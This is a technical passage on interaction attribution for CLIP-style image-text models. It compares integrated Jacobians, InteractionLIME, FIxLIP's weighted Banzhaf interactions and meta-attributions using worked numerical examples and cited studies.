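The pair values would add up to less than a third of the score. The other 0.21 is made up of 0.17 for the score of the two references, 0.03 for the main effect of the image as a whole and 0.01 for the main effect of the caption. Integrated Jacobians doesn't divide these parts because, as Baniecki and colleagues point out, it covers only interactions between the two inputs. The map would still be a valid division of Δ, but describing a value of 0.03 as a tenth of the score would be misleading when it is a third of the map's total.

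If the two references scored only 0.05 with each other, Δ would be −0.03. The pair values would then sum to a negative number even though the caption fits the image. Large reference terms could therefore help explain why the fifth model's maps were negative for the correct object. Shankar and colleagues excluded that model for this reason but left the cause open.

*Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2024) measured the reference terms for a model that compares sentences, using padding tokens as the reference for both inputs. Of the scores between a real sentence and its padding reference, 85.8% were between −0.1 and 0.1. The score between the two references was usually close to 1, because both were padding and went through the same encoder. The pair values therefore add up to roughly the score plus one. CLIP's references go through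 different encoders, so we have no reason to expect the score between them to be near 1, but these results don't show that it is near zero.

It is possible to remove the reference terms by changing the model. Because the score is a dot product, Δ can also be written as

$$\Delta = \bigl(g(a)-g(r_a)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(h(b)-h(r_b)\bigr)$$

This is the score of a model that subtracts the reference's vector from every vector it produces. The pair values add up exactly to this model's score, but its scores differ from the original model's, so it needs further training. The 2023 version of the method for sentences used such a model, with an unscaled dot product instead of the cosine, and the 2024 study restored the cosine. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the correlation with human ratings was 0.875 for the modified model and 0.878 for an unmodified model with the same extra training.

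Möller and colleagues then compared the maps of these two sentence models. For pairs that scored above 0.75, the rank correlation between their values was 0.81 when the method was applied at layer 11 of 12. For all pairs above 0.5, it was 0.60 at layer 10 and 0.40 at layer 9. The largest values agreed better. The overlap between the two top-ten lists, measured as shared pairs divided by all pairs on either list, was 0.83 at layer 11 and 0.60 at layer 8. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two trained models, since even exact maps would not match perfectly.

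Later work describes this evidence more favourably than the numbers justify. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports that the approximate values correlate "sufficiently" with the exact ones, and Shankar and colleagues cite the study as grounds for ignoring the reference terms in practice. The study supports these claims only for the deepest layers and for pairs with high scores, and it covers only sentences. A user can check whether the reference terms can be ignored for a given image and caption by computing the three reference scores, which takes one extra run of each encoder.

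### How the references and the path divide the credit

The choice of reference also affects how the values are distributed. In the two-feature example, moving the image reference from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes the four values from 1, 0, 4 and 4 to 1, 0, 3 and 3. Their sum falls from 9 to 7 because the new reference has a score of 2 with the caption.

A black reference image has a drawback if the method works directly on pixels. Every value includes the factor (*a* − *r_a*)ᵢ, which is zero wherever the photograph is black. The pixels of a perfectly black dog would therefore get a value of zero for every word, however much the dog affects the similarity score.

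The choice of path can also change how the total is divided, although the total is the same for any path between the same two points. Suppose one dimension of the image vector is the product of two patch features, *x₁x₂*, and both features go from 0 to 1. Along the straight line, each feature gets half the credit. If *x₁* changed first and *x₂* second, *x₂* would get all the credit, because the product stays at 0 until *x₂* starts to increase.

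These values can differ from the interactions in the first section, which compared scores with and without one patch while everything else stayed in place. In the same example, removing either feature alone lowers the product from 1 to 0, so that approach would assign the whole effect to each patch. Integrated Jacobians assigns half to each. Its values always add up to Δ, but they don't predict the effect of covering a single patch.

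### Attribution to a late layer

In practice, Moeller and colleagues apply the formula to the vectors at a late point in each encoder rather than to pixels, and let *g* and *h* stand for the remaining layers. The references are then the vectors that the black image and the padding tokens produce at the same point. By default, they use the second-last set of vectors, which in a vision transformer enter the final layer. After that layer, CLIP's patch vectors no longer affect the score, so the formula would give them all values of zero.

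This takes much less computation, but it changes what a value means. A high value for "dog" at some patch means that the vector at that position interacts with "dog" in the rest of the network. After so many rounds of self-attention, the information in that vector may have come from pixels elsewhere in the picture.

Words have the same problem, but a word's vector can only contain information from that word and earlier ones. In the caption "the boy will eat the cake", the vector at "cake" can contain information about "eat", so part of the value for "cake" may be due to "eat".

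The class token and the end marker, which don't correspond to any patch or word, may also account for part of Δ. Both belong to the sequences whose values add up to Δ, but an array of height × width × tokens has no cell for the class token, so the values in a heatmap don't have to add up to Δ. If most of the class token's information about the dog came from earlier layers, the dog's patches get credit only for what they add in the last layer. Moeller and colleagues don't report the size of the class token's share.

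The choice of layer can change the sign of a value. When Möller and colleagues applied the method to a sentence model in 2023, 38% of the values at layer 11 were negative, while 95% of those at the output were positive. In one sentence pair, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence and contributed negatively at layers 7 and 11, but the map at the output did not show this negative contribution. These maps all explained the same score from the same model, so a map is hard to interpret unless the reader knows its layer.

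### Steps, memory and time

Applying the method to an earlier layer would connect the values more closely to the original patches and words, but the average derivative is then harder to approximate. Möller and colleagues measured the error as the gap between the sum of the pair values and the score. At layer 9 of their sentence model, 50 steps left an average error of 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.002, and for the earliest layers the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 steps. In another model of the same depth, 2,500 steps reduced the error to 0.01 even at the input. The number of steps therefore has to be chosen for each model and layer.

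For CLIP, Moeller and colleagues use 50 steps. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports that the original work on integrated gradients recommended between 20 and 300, and it also tested how much the number matters when explaining image classifiers. The values were ranked almost the same with 20 steps as with 300, with a correlation above 0.998. That test covered models with one input, but for dual encoders anyone can check the result directly by computing Δ from the four scores and comparing it with the sum of *A*, as long as the sum includes the class token and the end marker.

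The method doesn't require changing the model's code. PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, lets users attach a function called a hook to any layer. The hook replaces the layer's vectors with the 50 points on the path, which the remaining layers can process as a batch.

Most of the computation goes into the Jacobians. A backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients, gives the derivatives of one output number at a time. An image vector with 512 dimensions therefore needs 512 backward passes at each of the 50 steps, or 25,600 in total, although each covers only the layers after the chosen point. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), which proposes another way to compute interaction maps, notes that integrated Jacobians and similar methods "take much longer to compute". A heatmap for a single phrase needs only 50 backward passes on the image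 side, because *g*(*x*) · ψ is a single number once ψ is known.

The factorised form also solves the memory problem. A program can compute the patch and token vectors before multiplying them, so it never has to build the array of 2.3 billion entries. The patch vectors contain about 100,000 numbers and the token vectors about 15,000. The image Jacobian is larger, at 77 million numbers per step, or 0.3 gigabytes. Keeping all 50 steps in memory would take about 15 gigabytes, but a program can add each step to a running average and discard it.

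Because the patch vectors don't depend on the caption, a search service could compute them once per image and reuse them to explain every later query. Storing them would take 196 times as much space as the image vector alone.

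## Measuring interactions by masking patches and words

Another way to find interactions is to hide random parts of the image and the caption, record the score, and repeat this many times. This doesn't need gradients, so it avoids the choice of layer that complicates integrated Jacobians. However, it needs a very large number of scores, and the masked inputs are unlike real photographs and captions.

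### InteractionLIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is an older masking method for models with one input. Given an image, it divides it into small regions and replaces random subsets of them with the average of neighbouring pixels, as *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes. It then fits a linear model to the outputs and uses each region's weight as the measure of its importance.

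Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*, extended this idea to pairs of inputs. Moeller and colleagues reimplemented their method, InteractionLIME, for CLIP. They describe each masked image by a list of zeros and ones, *zᵃ*, with a 1 for every visible patch, and each masked caption by a similar list, *zᵇ*. A simple model, called a surrogate, then predicts the score from the two lists:

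$$\varphi(z^a,z^b) = (z^a)^\top W z^b + c = \sum_{i,j} z^a_i\,W_{ij}\,z^b_j + c$$

The weight *W_ij* counts only when patch *i* and token *j* are both visible, so *W* serves as the interaction map. To find *W* and the constant *c*, Moeller and colleagues drew 1,000 random masks, hiding each patch and token with a probability of 0.3, and minimised the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{n}\pi_n\,\bigl(s_n-\varphi(z^a_n,z^b_n)\bigr)^2$$

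Here *sₙ* is CLIP's score for the *n*-th masked pair. The weight *πₙ* is the average of two cosine similarities, one between the masked and original images and one between the masked and original captions. Masked pairs whose CLIP embeddings are closer to those of the originals therefore count more.

The surrogate has no main-effect terms, so any effect a patch has on its own must go into *W* or *c*. In the dog example from the first section, the four scores were 0.30, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.21, and the interaction was 0.05. A surrogate with one patch and one word predicts *c* for the three cases where something is hidden and *c* + *W* when both are visible. With equal weights, the best fit is *c* = 0.223 and *W* = 0.077, so *W* overstates the interaction by about half.

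InteractionLIME works better for captions than for images. In tests that removed the most important parts first, it did slightly better than integrated Jacobians on caption tokens but clearly worse on image patches. Moeller and colleagues suspect the number of samples is responsible, since a caption has about 10 tokens and an image about 200 patches. With 1,000 samples, there are about 100 per token but only 5 per patch. *W* has about 2,000 entries, so there are more unknowns than scores, and many different maps fit the data equally well. The settings of the fitting procedure determine which map it produces, and Moeller and colleagues needed extensive tuning before it converged reliably.

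### The model behind FIxLIP

FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, adds the missing main effects and uses far more scores. It takes its terminology from cooperative game theory, which studies how much each player contributes to what a group achieves. The players are the image patches and the caption tokens. A mask *M* is the set of players that stay visible, and the value of the game, *ν*(*M*), is the similarity score with the other players hidden.

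FIxLIP approximates this game with a constant, a main effect for every patch and token, and a value for every pair:

$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

A pair can be a patch and a token, two patches, or two tokens. In the dog example, this model reproduces all four scores exactly, with a constant of 0.21, main effects of 0.03 and 0.01, and an interaction of 0.05.

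An exact fit is generally impossible for real inputs. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 2²²⁶ possible masks, while the model has 25,652 adjustable numbers. FIxLIP therefore looks for the values that minimise a weighted squared error over all masks:

$$\sum_{M} p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\,\bigl(\nu(M)-\hat\nu(M)\bigr)^2$$

Here *n* is the total number of patches and tokens, and |*M*| is the number that *M* leaves visible. The weight of a mask is the probability of getting it if each patch and token independently stays visible with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.5 every mask has the same weight. Raising *p* shifts weight toward masks that hide fewer patches and tokens. InteractionLIME's hiding probability of 0.3 corresponds to *p* = 0.7.

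With 226 patches and tokens, an average of 158 stay visible at *p* = 0.7, and nearly all random masks leave between 140 and 180 visible. The chance that a mask hides nothing is about 1 in 10³⁵, so the samples will practically never include the original image and caption, whose score the user wants to explain. FIxLIP extrapolates that score from partly hidden versions, so the fitted values don't have to add up to the original score.

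### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

The fitted pair values also have a meaning that doesn't depend on the regression. Take a patch and a word, and hide or show everything else at random, with each part visible with probability *p*. Compute the four-score difference for the pair against this background, then repeat with new backgrounds and average the results. This average is the weighted Banzhaf interaction:

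$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T} p^{|T|}(1-p)^{n-2-|T|}\,\bigl[\nu(T\cup\{i,j\})-\nu(T\cup\{i\})-\nu(T\cup\{j\})+\nu(T)\bigr]$$

*T* runs over all sets of other patches and tokens. The Banzhaf index originally measured a player's power in a game. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) introduced the version with adjustable probabilities and showed that it equals the pair value in the best weighted fit. FIxLIP can therefore estimate all the averages with a single regression instead of computing four scores for every pair and background.

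The interaction in the first section used only one background, with everything else visible. Averaging over many backgrounds changes the result when several patches show the same thing. Suppose two patches show the same dog, and the score rises by 0.06 whenever the word "dog" and at least one of the two patches are visible. The four-score difference for the first patch and the word is 0.06 when the second patch is hidden and 0 when it is visible, because the second patch and the word already produce the full increase. If the second patch is visible with probability *p*, the average is 0.06(1 − *p*).

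The two patches also interact with each other. While the word is visible, either patch is enough, so their four-score difference is 0.06 − 0.06 − 0.06 + 0 = −0.06. With the word hidden it is 0, so the average is −0.06*p*. The formulas of Marichal and Mathonet also give the other fitted values:

| | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patch with "dog" | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
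| The two patches with each other | −0.018 | −0.030 | −0.042 |
| Main effect of each patch and of "dog" | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Constant | −0.002 | −0.008 | −0.021 |
| Predicted score with everything visible | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.062 |

The link between a patch and "dog" is more than twice as strong at *p* = 0.3 as at *p* = 0.7, although the model and the inputs are the same in every column. A high *p* makes redundant patches look weak because another patch with the same content is usually visible. The effect would be stronger if many patches showed the dog.

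The prediction for the full input is closest to the true value of 0.06 when *p* is high. It is never exact, because the score in this example depends on three things together and FIxLIP's model has no terms beyond pairs. None of the three raises the score by itself, but at *p* = 0.7 the fit gives each a main effect of 0.029 to make up for the missing three-way term. A main effect in a FIxLIP map therefore doesn't show what a patch would do with everything else hidden.

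The sign of an interaction can also depend on *p*. Marichal and Mathonet describe a vote among three players in which any two form a majority. The interaction between two of them is 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the third takes part. It is positive when the third is usually absent, because the two need each other, and negative when the third is usually present, because either of them is enough. A CLIP score that rises when any two of three patches are visible would behave the same way, with an interaction of 0.4 times the rise at *p* = 0.3 and −0.4 times at *p* = 0.7. A published map needs to be labelled with its *p* so that readers can interpret its colours.

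### From pairs to a single-input map

FIxLIP's values can be converted into one value per patch and per token with the formula

$$b_i = e_i + p\sum_{j\neq i} e_{ij}$$

Baniecki and colleagues proved that *bᵢ* is the weighted Banzhaf value of *i* in the fitted model, which is the average change in the predicted score when *i* becomes visible against a random background. Each partner *j* is visible with probability *p*, so its pair value with *i* is weighted by *p*.

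In the example with two dog patches and *p* = 0.7, the first patch gets 0.029 + 0.7 × (0.018 − 0.042), or about 0.013. Direct calculation gives the same result, because showing the patch adds 0.06 only if the word is visible and the other patch is hidden, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

This conversion puts patches and words on a common scale, whereas Grad-ECLIP computes separate maps for the image and the caption. Baniecki and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of an elephant and a white bird. If each map is rescaled to its own maximum, the patch with the bird looks as important as the word "elephant", but on a common scale the word is clearly stronger.

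The conversion also loses information because positive and negative pairs can cancel out. A patch that raises the score with one word and lowers it equally with another can end up with a value near zero.

### How Shapley interactions differ

Many explanation methods use the Shapley value, which divides a group's total among its players. Shapley interactions average the same four-score difference as weighted Banzhaf interactions but weight the backgrounds differently. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives a formula in which every background size has the same total weight. For a pair among 226 patches and tokens, the background can have 0 to 224 visible parts, which makes 225 equally weighted sizes. Backgrounds with 1 visible part therefore have as much total weight as those with 112. Drawing *p* uniformly between 0 and 1 for each background would produce the same average.

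When Shapley interactions are added to the ordinary Shapley values of the single players, the total generally doesn't match the score. Tsai and colleagues developed a different version, Faith-Shap, to correct this. It fits a model of main effects and pairs in which the constant must equal the score with everything hidden, and all the other values must add up to the difference between the full score and that constant. In the dog example, its prediction for the full input would be exactly 0.06.

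FIxLIP gives up this guarantee for two reasons. Users can choose *p* to keep the masked inputs closer to normal ones, and the weights can be split into one set for images and one for captions, which the sampling method requires. Baniecki and colleagues write that nobody knows whether Shapley weights can be split this way.

### Two million scores from a few thousand encodings

The simplest method draws one random mask for the whole input and compares the masked image with the masked caption, which requires two encodings per score. FIxLIP instead draws image masks and caption masks separately and compares every masked image with every masked caption. With *m* of each, 2*m* encodings give *m*² scores. For example, 1,448 masked images and 1,448 masked captions give about 2.1 million (2²¹) scores from 2,896 encodings. The comparisons are dot products, which take almost no compute.

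This works because the encoders are independent, which is also why the integrated Jacobians method can split its double integral. If the image encoder also took the caption as input, each of the 2.1 million combinations would need its own run.

Baniecki and colleagues use a budget of 2²¹ scores in their main experiments. They use more image masks than caption masks because an image usually has more patches than a caption has tokens. They start with 1,448 masks each for the image and the caption, then multiply the number of image masks by the ratio of patches to tokens and divide the number of caption masks by the same ratio. For 196 patches and 30 tokens, this gives about 9,460 masked images and 222 masked captions.

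On a SigLIP 2 model with 32-pixel patches, this sampling made the model's part of the calculation run more than 20 times as fast. The full calculation, including drawing the masks and solving the regression, ran about 5 times as fast. In their comparisons, Baniecki and colleagues could compute only 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) scores for the Shapley version in a similar running time. Changing *p* doesn't affect the running time.

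The 2.1 million scores contain less information than the same number of independent ones, because every masked image appears in many of them. If one masked image is unusual, all its scores are affected. Baniecki and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate of the squared error is correct on average, and they put limits on its variance. With *m* masks on each side, the variance can be as low as it would be with *m*² independent scores, or about as high as with *m*/2. For *m* = 1,448, that is equivalent to having between 724 and 2.1 million independent scores. The result applies to the estimated error of a given map and doesn't directly give the uncertainty of a single patch-word value. A user can check that uncertainty by running the method again with new masks and comparing the maps.

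### Reducing the number of pairs

With 196 patches and 30 tokens, there are 25,425 pairs. Only 5,880 join a patch to a token, while 19,110 join two patches and 435 join two tokens.

The sampling scheme can't determine all of these values, even with two million scores. The constant, main effects and token pairs of a 30-token caption give 466 unknowns that depend only on the caption, but the sample contains just 222 different masked captions, and comparing each with thousands of images doesn't add more. The image side has the same problem, with about 19,300 unknowns and 9,460 masked images. This isn't a problem for a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, which has only 49 patches.

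Baniecki and colleagues use two shortcuts for larger models. One is to first compute a single-input map, which takes little compute, then keep the 72 patches and tokens with the largest absolute values and fit only the 2,556 pairs among them. They split the 72 between patches and tokens roughly in proportion to the number of each, with at least five for the caption. In the example, 62 patches and 10 tokens remain, so two thirds of the caption has no interaction values. The selection can also miss important pairs, because a patch whose positive and negative interactions cancel out has a low value in the single-input map and is dropped before its interactions are estimated.

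The other shortcut is to fit only the 5,880 patch-token pairs. Because the masks are independent, leaving out some pairs doesn't change what the remaining pair values estimate, but it does change the main effects. In the dog example at *p* = 0.7, removing the patch-patch pair leaves each patch's interaction with "dog" at 0.018, but the main effect of each patch falls from 0.029 to 0. The converted single-input value stays at 0.013. Main effects from two FIxLIP maps are therefore comparable only if both maps include the same pairs.

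### How to hide a patch or a word

All of these values depend on what replaces the hidden content. Before encoding an image, CLIP's software subtracts an average colour from every pixel and rescales the result. FIxLIP sets a hidden patch to zero after this step, so the patch takes on the average colour, a brownish grey. Moeller and colleagues' version of InteractionLIME uses the average of the image being explained. Like the black reference image of integrated Jacobians, these replacements make some content hard to detect. For example, hiding part of a wall that is the same grey as the replacement changes nothing. A hidden patch also doesn't disappear completely, because the encoder still adds its position vector.

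FIxLIP hides caption tokens with the attention mask, a built-in list that determines which tokens the others can use. A hidden token keeps its position, but the other tokens get no information from it. FIxLIP always keeps the start and end markers active and doesn't assign them a value. Baniecki and colleagues checked that the score with everything hidden is about the same for captions of different lengths.

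They also mention alternatives, such as deleting the word from the caption or replacing it with a token for unknown words. Deleting "next" from "the dog next to the bicycle" would move the words after it forward, so the score would reflect both the missing word and the new positions. The attention mask avoids this but produces a sequence with a gap, which ordinary captions don't have. Some words, such as "goldfish" in SigLIP's tokenizer, also consist of several tokens, so some masks show only part of the word.

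When many parts are hidden, the input no longer resembles anything in the training data. An image may be mostly grey squares, and a caption may consist of "a" and "on". If each word of "a dog on a sofa" is one token, 17% of the masked captions are empty at *p* = 0.3, compared with 0.2% at *p* = 0.7. The model still returns a score, which the regression fits like any other. The resulting interaction may describe how CLIP reacts to grey squares and stray words rather than how it processes the photograph and its caption.

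Baniecki and colleagues chose weighted Banzhaf interactions mainly to reduce this problem by raising *p*. In their tests, maps fitted at *p* = 0.7 predicted scores for heavily masked inputs much better than maps fitted at *p* = 0.3 did for lightly masked ones. But a high *p* hides the contribution of redundant patches, as the dog example showed, and large objects nearly always cover several patches. Comparing maps fitted at two or three values of *p* can show which links depend on this choice.

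### Comparison with integrated Jacobians

Integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP both produce a value for each patch-token pair. Integrated Jacobians divides a single four-score difference for the whole image and caption among the pairs, while FIxLIP estimates how each pair affects the score across many partly hidden inputs. FIxLIP's values don't have to add up to a set total, but together they predict the score for any mask.

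The units also differ, because Baniecki and colleagues explain the score after CLIP has multiplied it by its learned constant, about 100. An interaction of 0.05 in the cosine therefore appears as 5. The constant is about 117 for SigLIP and 112 for SigLIP 2, so values from different models need rescaling before they can be compared.

FIxLIP hides patches in the input image, so a patch's value comes from the pixels at that position. With integrated Jacobians at a late layer, a patch's value comes from a vector that may contain information from the whole image. FIxLIP also doesn't need to store Jacobians. Baniecki and colleagues ran out of memory when they used the published code for integrated Jacobians on the CLIP model with 16-pixel patches and captions of more than 24 tokens.

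Moeller and colleagues object to InteractionLIME because it explains a fitted approximation of CLIP rather than CLIP itself. The same objection applies to FIxLIP, although the scores it is fitted to come from the unmodified model and the error of the fit can be measured. Baniecki and colleagues think the integrated Jacobians method predicts the scores of masked inputs less well than FIxLIP because it leaves out main effects and interactions between pairs of patches or pairs of words.

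Interactions between two patches or between two words matter even though CLIP encodes the image and caption separately. Self-attention mixes information across patches, and CLIP scales the image vector to length one, so adding a patch changes the weight of all the others. In the photograph with the elephant and the bird, the word "elephant" had strong positive interactions with the patches showing the animal's body and with the word "small" in the caption. A map of only patch-token pairs cannot show the link between the two words.

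The extra terms also let a user search for combinations of patches and words that the model scores highly together. Baniecki and colleagues start from one patch or token and keep adding the one that raises the predicted score most. With 226 patches and tokens, searching every possible set size can take a few minutes. For the same photograph, the best set of seven contained patches and words related to the elephant. Starting from "bird" led to a set of four about the bird, which could slightly lower the score. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that the match is clearer when the model is given the elephant alone.

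## Phrases, and how one word changes another word's map

FIxLIP and integrated Jacobians give "hot" and "dog" separate values at every patch, although a hot dog is not a kind of dog. In "black dog", by contrast, the adjective narrows down which dog is meant. *Follow the Flow* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, makes the same distinction between compounds such as "teddy bear", which name a distinct thing, and phrases such as "broken mirror", which describe a thing's condition. In both kinds of phrase, the words have a joint meaning that a map with one value per word can miss.

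### How CLIP handles phrases

CLIP's score for a phrase depends heavily on how the words combine, not just on which words it contains. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Compound Nouns?* (Kumar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on 400 compound nouns with three images each. For "snow ball", one image shows a snowball, one shows snow and one shows a ball. CLIP scored the right image highest in 78.25% of cases, compared with 96.25% accuracy for people and 33.33% for random guessing. CLIP's accuracy fell to 41.00% when the two nouns were reversed.

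Kumar and colleagues conclude that CLIP has the most trouble when one noun modifies the other, as in "coffee grain", and the least when neither noun is visible in the picture, as in "cricket bat". But they compare numbers of errors rather than error rates, and the first group has 199 compounds while the second has 95.

The text vector can also contain information that the score barely uses. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained simple classifiers on the vectors of captions such as "blue cylinder and red cube" to name the colour of one of the objects. The classifiers were right 99 to 100% of the time on new combinations. CLIP itself chose the correct caption for an image over one with the colours swapped only 50 to 56% of the time. Multiplying the text vector by a learned matrix raised this to at least 94%,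 which confirms that the vector contained the information. Without the matrix, the two captions often have nearly the same score, so a method that explains the score has almost the same total to divide for both.

Adjectives can still visibly change a map. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the Grad-ECLIP map for "toy" highlighted all three toys in a picture, and adding the colour singled out the right one.

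### What pair values leave out

Suppose a patch shows a hot dog, and the score rises by 0.06 only when the patch, "hot" and "dog" are all visible. FIxLIP has no term for three parts together, so it spreads the effect over the pairs. At *p* = 0.5, the patch gets 0.03 with each word. These two pairs would get the same values if each word separately raised the score by 0.03 whenever the patch was visible.

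The full FIxLIP model offers a clue, since the interaction value between the two words is 0.03 in the first case and 0 in the second, but this value doesn't show which patches are involved. It is also unavailable if the user fits only patch-token pairs to save computation. Baniecki and colleagues leave interactions among three or more parts to future work.

Integrated Jacobians has a related problem because a word's value at a late layer can be partly due to earlier words. In "hot dog", for example, the value for "dog" may reflect a meaning that depends on "hot". Moeller and colleagues add the values of a phrase's words to get a map for the whole phrase, but the sum doesn't show how much comes from the combination.

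### Treating an attribution as a game

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, measure how much one feature changes the attribution of another. Their method starts from any single-input method that works on masked inputs, such as integrated gradients or Grad-ECLIP. Let *aᵢ*(*S*) be the attribution of feature *i* when only the features in the set *S* are visible. Feature *i* always stays visible, and the other features are the players in a game whose value is *aᵢ*. The meta-attribution of *j* to *i* is the Shapley value of player *j* in this game:

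$$m_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{1}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{|S|}}\,\bigl[a_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-a_i(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *d* features. An equivalent procedure is to reveal the other features one at a time, note how much *aᵢ* changes when *j* appears, and average this change over all possible orders.

The attribution of *i* with every other feature hidden is its individual effect, *m*ᵢ→ᵢ. In any order, the changes lead from this starting value to the attribution with everything visible, so the parts always sum to the original attribution:

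$$a_i = m_{i\to i}+\sum_{j\neq i}m_{j\to i}$$

### How interactions leak into individual terms

Earlier methods already explained explanations by applying an attribution method to its own output. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli call these serial methods and show their weakness with the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_1x_2^2$$

Take *x₁* = 2 and *x₂* = 3, with zeros as the reference. The function's value is 20. With *x₂* hidden it is 2, and with *x₁* hidden it is 0. So *x₁* has an individual effect of 2, *x₂* has none, and the remaining 18 is their interaction.

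Integrated gradients gives 8 to *x₁* and 12 to *x₂*. Integrated Hessians, a serial method, applies integrated gradients again to divide each number between the two features. The table compares the result with meta-attributions, and makes the same comparison for the Shapley value.

| | Integrated Hessians | Meta-attributions of integrated gradients | Serial Shapley value | Meta-attributions of the Shapley value |
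|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x₁* alone | 4 | 2 | 6.5 | 2 |
| *x₂* alone | 8 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| *x₂*'s effect on *x₁*'s attribution | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 |
| *x₁*'s effect on *x₂*'s attribution | 4 | 12 | 4.5 | 9 |
| **Sum** | **20** | **20** | **20** | **20** |

Integrated Hessians gives *x₂* an individual value of 8, although *x₂* does nothing by itself. Part of the interaction ends up in the individual terms, a problem called leakage, because the second step moves both features from zero to their real values together. While *x₂* grows, *x₁* is already above zero, so *x₂* appears to change its own attribution even though the change depends on both. Meta-attributions separate the two effects by keeping the target feature at its real value and letting only the other feature appear or disappear. Integrated Jacobians doesn't have this problem because it has no individual terms.

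The parts sum to the attribution even if the attribution itself is wrong. For example, multiplying each feature by its gradient, a common shortcut, gives 20 to *x₁* and 36 to *x₂*, a total of 56 for a function whose value is 20. The meta-attributions would still add up exactly to these inflated numbers. The method also determines which feature appears to have the larger effect on the other. With integrated gradients, *x₁* affects *x₂*'s attribution twice as much as the reverse, while with the Shapley value the two effects are equal. The function is the same in both cases, so the asymmetry doesn't show that one feature acts on the other inside the model.

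### Words as players and patches as targets

For CLIP, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli use the caption's tokens as players and an image patch as the target. They compute the patch's Grad-ECLIP value for different masked captions and calculate how much each word changes it. Suppose a picture shows a live dog beside a sausage in a bun. With invented numbers, the Grad-ECLIP values of two patches might be:

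| Visible words | Patch with the sausage | Patch with the live dog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| "hot" | 0.1 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "hot dog" | 0.6 | 0.1 |

At the sausage, "dog" adds 0.1 if it appears first and 0.5 if it appears after "hot", so its meta-attribution is the average, 0.3. At the live dog, it adds 0.5 if it appears first and 0.1 after "hot", which also averages 0.3. The map for "dog" would give both patches the same value, even though the full phrase favours the sausage. The values for "hot" are 0.3 at the sausage and −0.2 at the live dog.

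The interaction between the two words is positive for the sausage and negative for the live dog. Applying the four-score difference to the patch values gives 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.4 for the sausage and 0.1 − 0 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.4 for the live dog. Each value measures how two words interact at one patch, which is the three-part information that FIxLIP lacks.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli computed such maps for MetaCLIP-2, a dual encoder with two billion parameters. For a generated picture and the words "hot", "dog" and "eating", they mapped where each pair of words jointly strengthens or weakens a patch's attribution. In a photograph with a dog and a hydrant, the map for "dog" differed from the map for the pair "black" and "dog". The tokenizer splits "hydrant" into "hydr" and "ant", and the method can also measure their joint effect. In a photograph of a Yorkshire terrier and another dog,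 the method linked the piece "york" to both dogs, but the combination of "york" and "shire" only to the terrier.

These examples are single pictures. The meta-attributions also have the same limits as Grad-ECLIP, so they aren't shares of the similarity score. Because Grad-ECLIP sets negative totals to zero, adding "hot" seems to have no effect at a patch that lowers the score for both "dog" and "hot dog".

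The number of masked captions doubles with each token. A caption with 10 tokens has 1,024 versions, which is manageable, but one with 30 has more than a billion. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli compute the exact values for fewer than 20 players and recommend sampling for more.

How the method hides words may also matter. By default it deletes them. In a test with several objects per picture, hiding them with the attention mask or replacing them with a filler word changed the scores by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this result is weak evidence about phrases, because the captions in that test named up to four separate objects, such as a fish and a koala. Deleting one name from such a list doesn't change the meaning of the others, whereas deleting "hot" from "hot dog" leaves the name of an animal.

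### Grouping tokens before measuring

The alternative is to treat a phrase as one player from the start, which is attractive because tokenizers split some words into pieces. In one FIxLIP example from Baniecki and colleagues, the most important piece of text was "ant", the end of "hydrant". The problem is worse for medical terms. The tokenizer of BiomedCLIP, a dual encoder for medical images and text, splits "saddle embolus" (a blood clot that straddles a fork in an artery) into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us".

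Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, add grouping to FIxLIP. If *π*(*i*) is the group that token *i* belongs to and *M′* is the set of visible groups, the score in the new game is

$$\nu'(M')=\nu\bigl(\{i:\pi(i)\in M'\}\bigr)$$

Hiding a group hides all its tokens together, so the model never receives "sad" without "dle". The rest of FIxLIP works as before, with groups in place of text tokens.

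They compared four ways of forming groups with spaCy, a program that analyses grammar. The first keeps the original tokens, and the second joins the pieces of each word. The third joins noun phrases, such as "the right kidney", and leaves everything else separate. The fourth, smart_depth, uses the sentence's dependency tree, a record of which words modify which others. It joins a main word with its modifiers, then with the modifiers of those modifiers, and so on.

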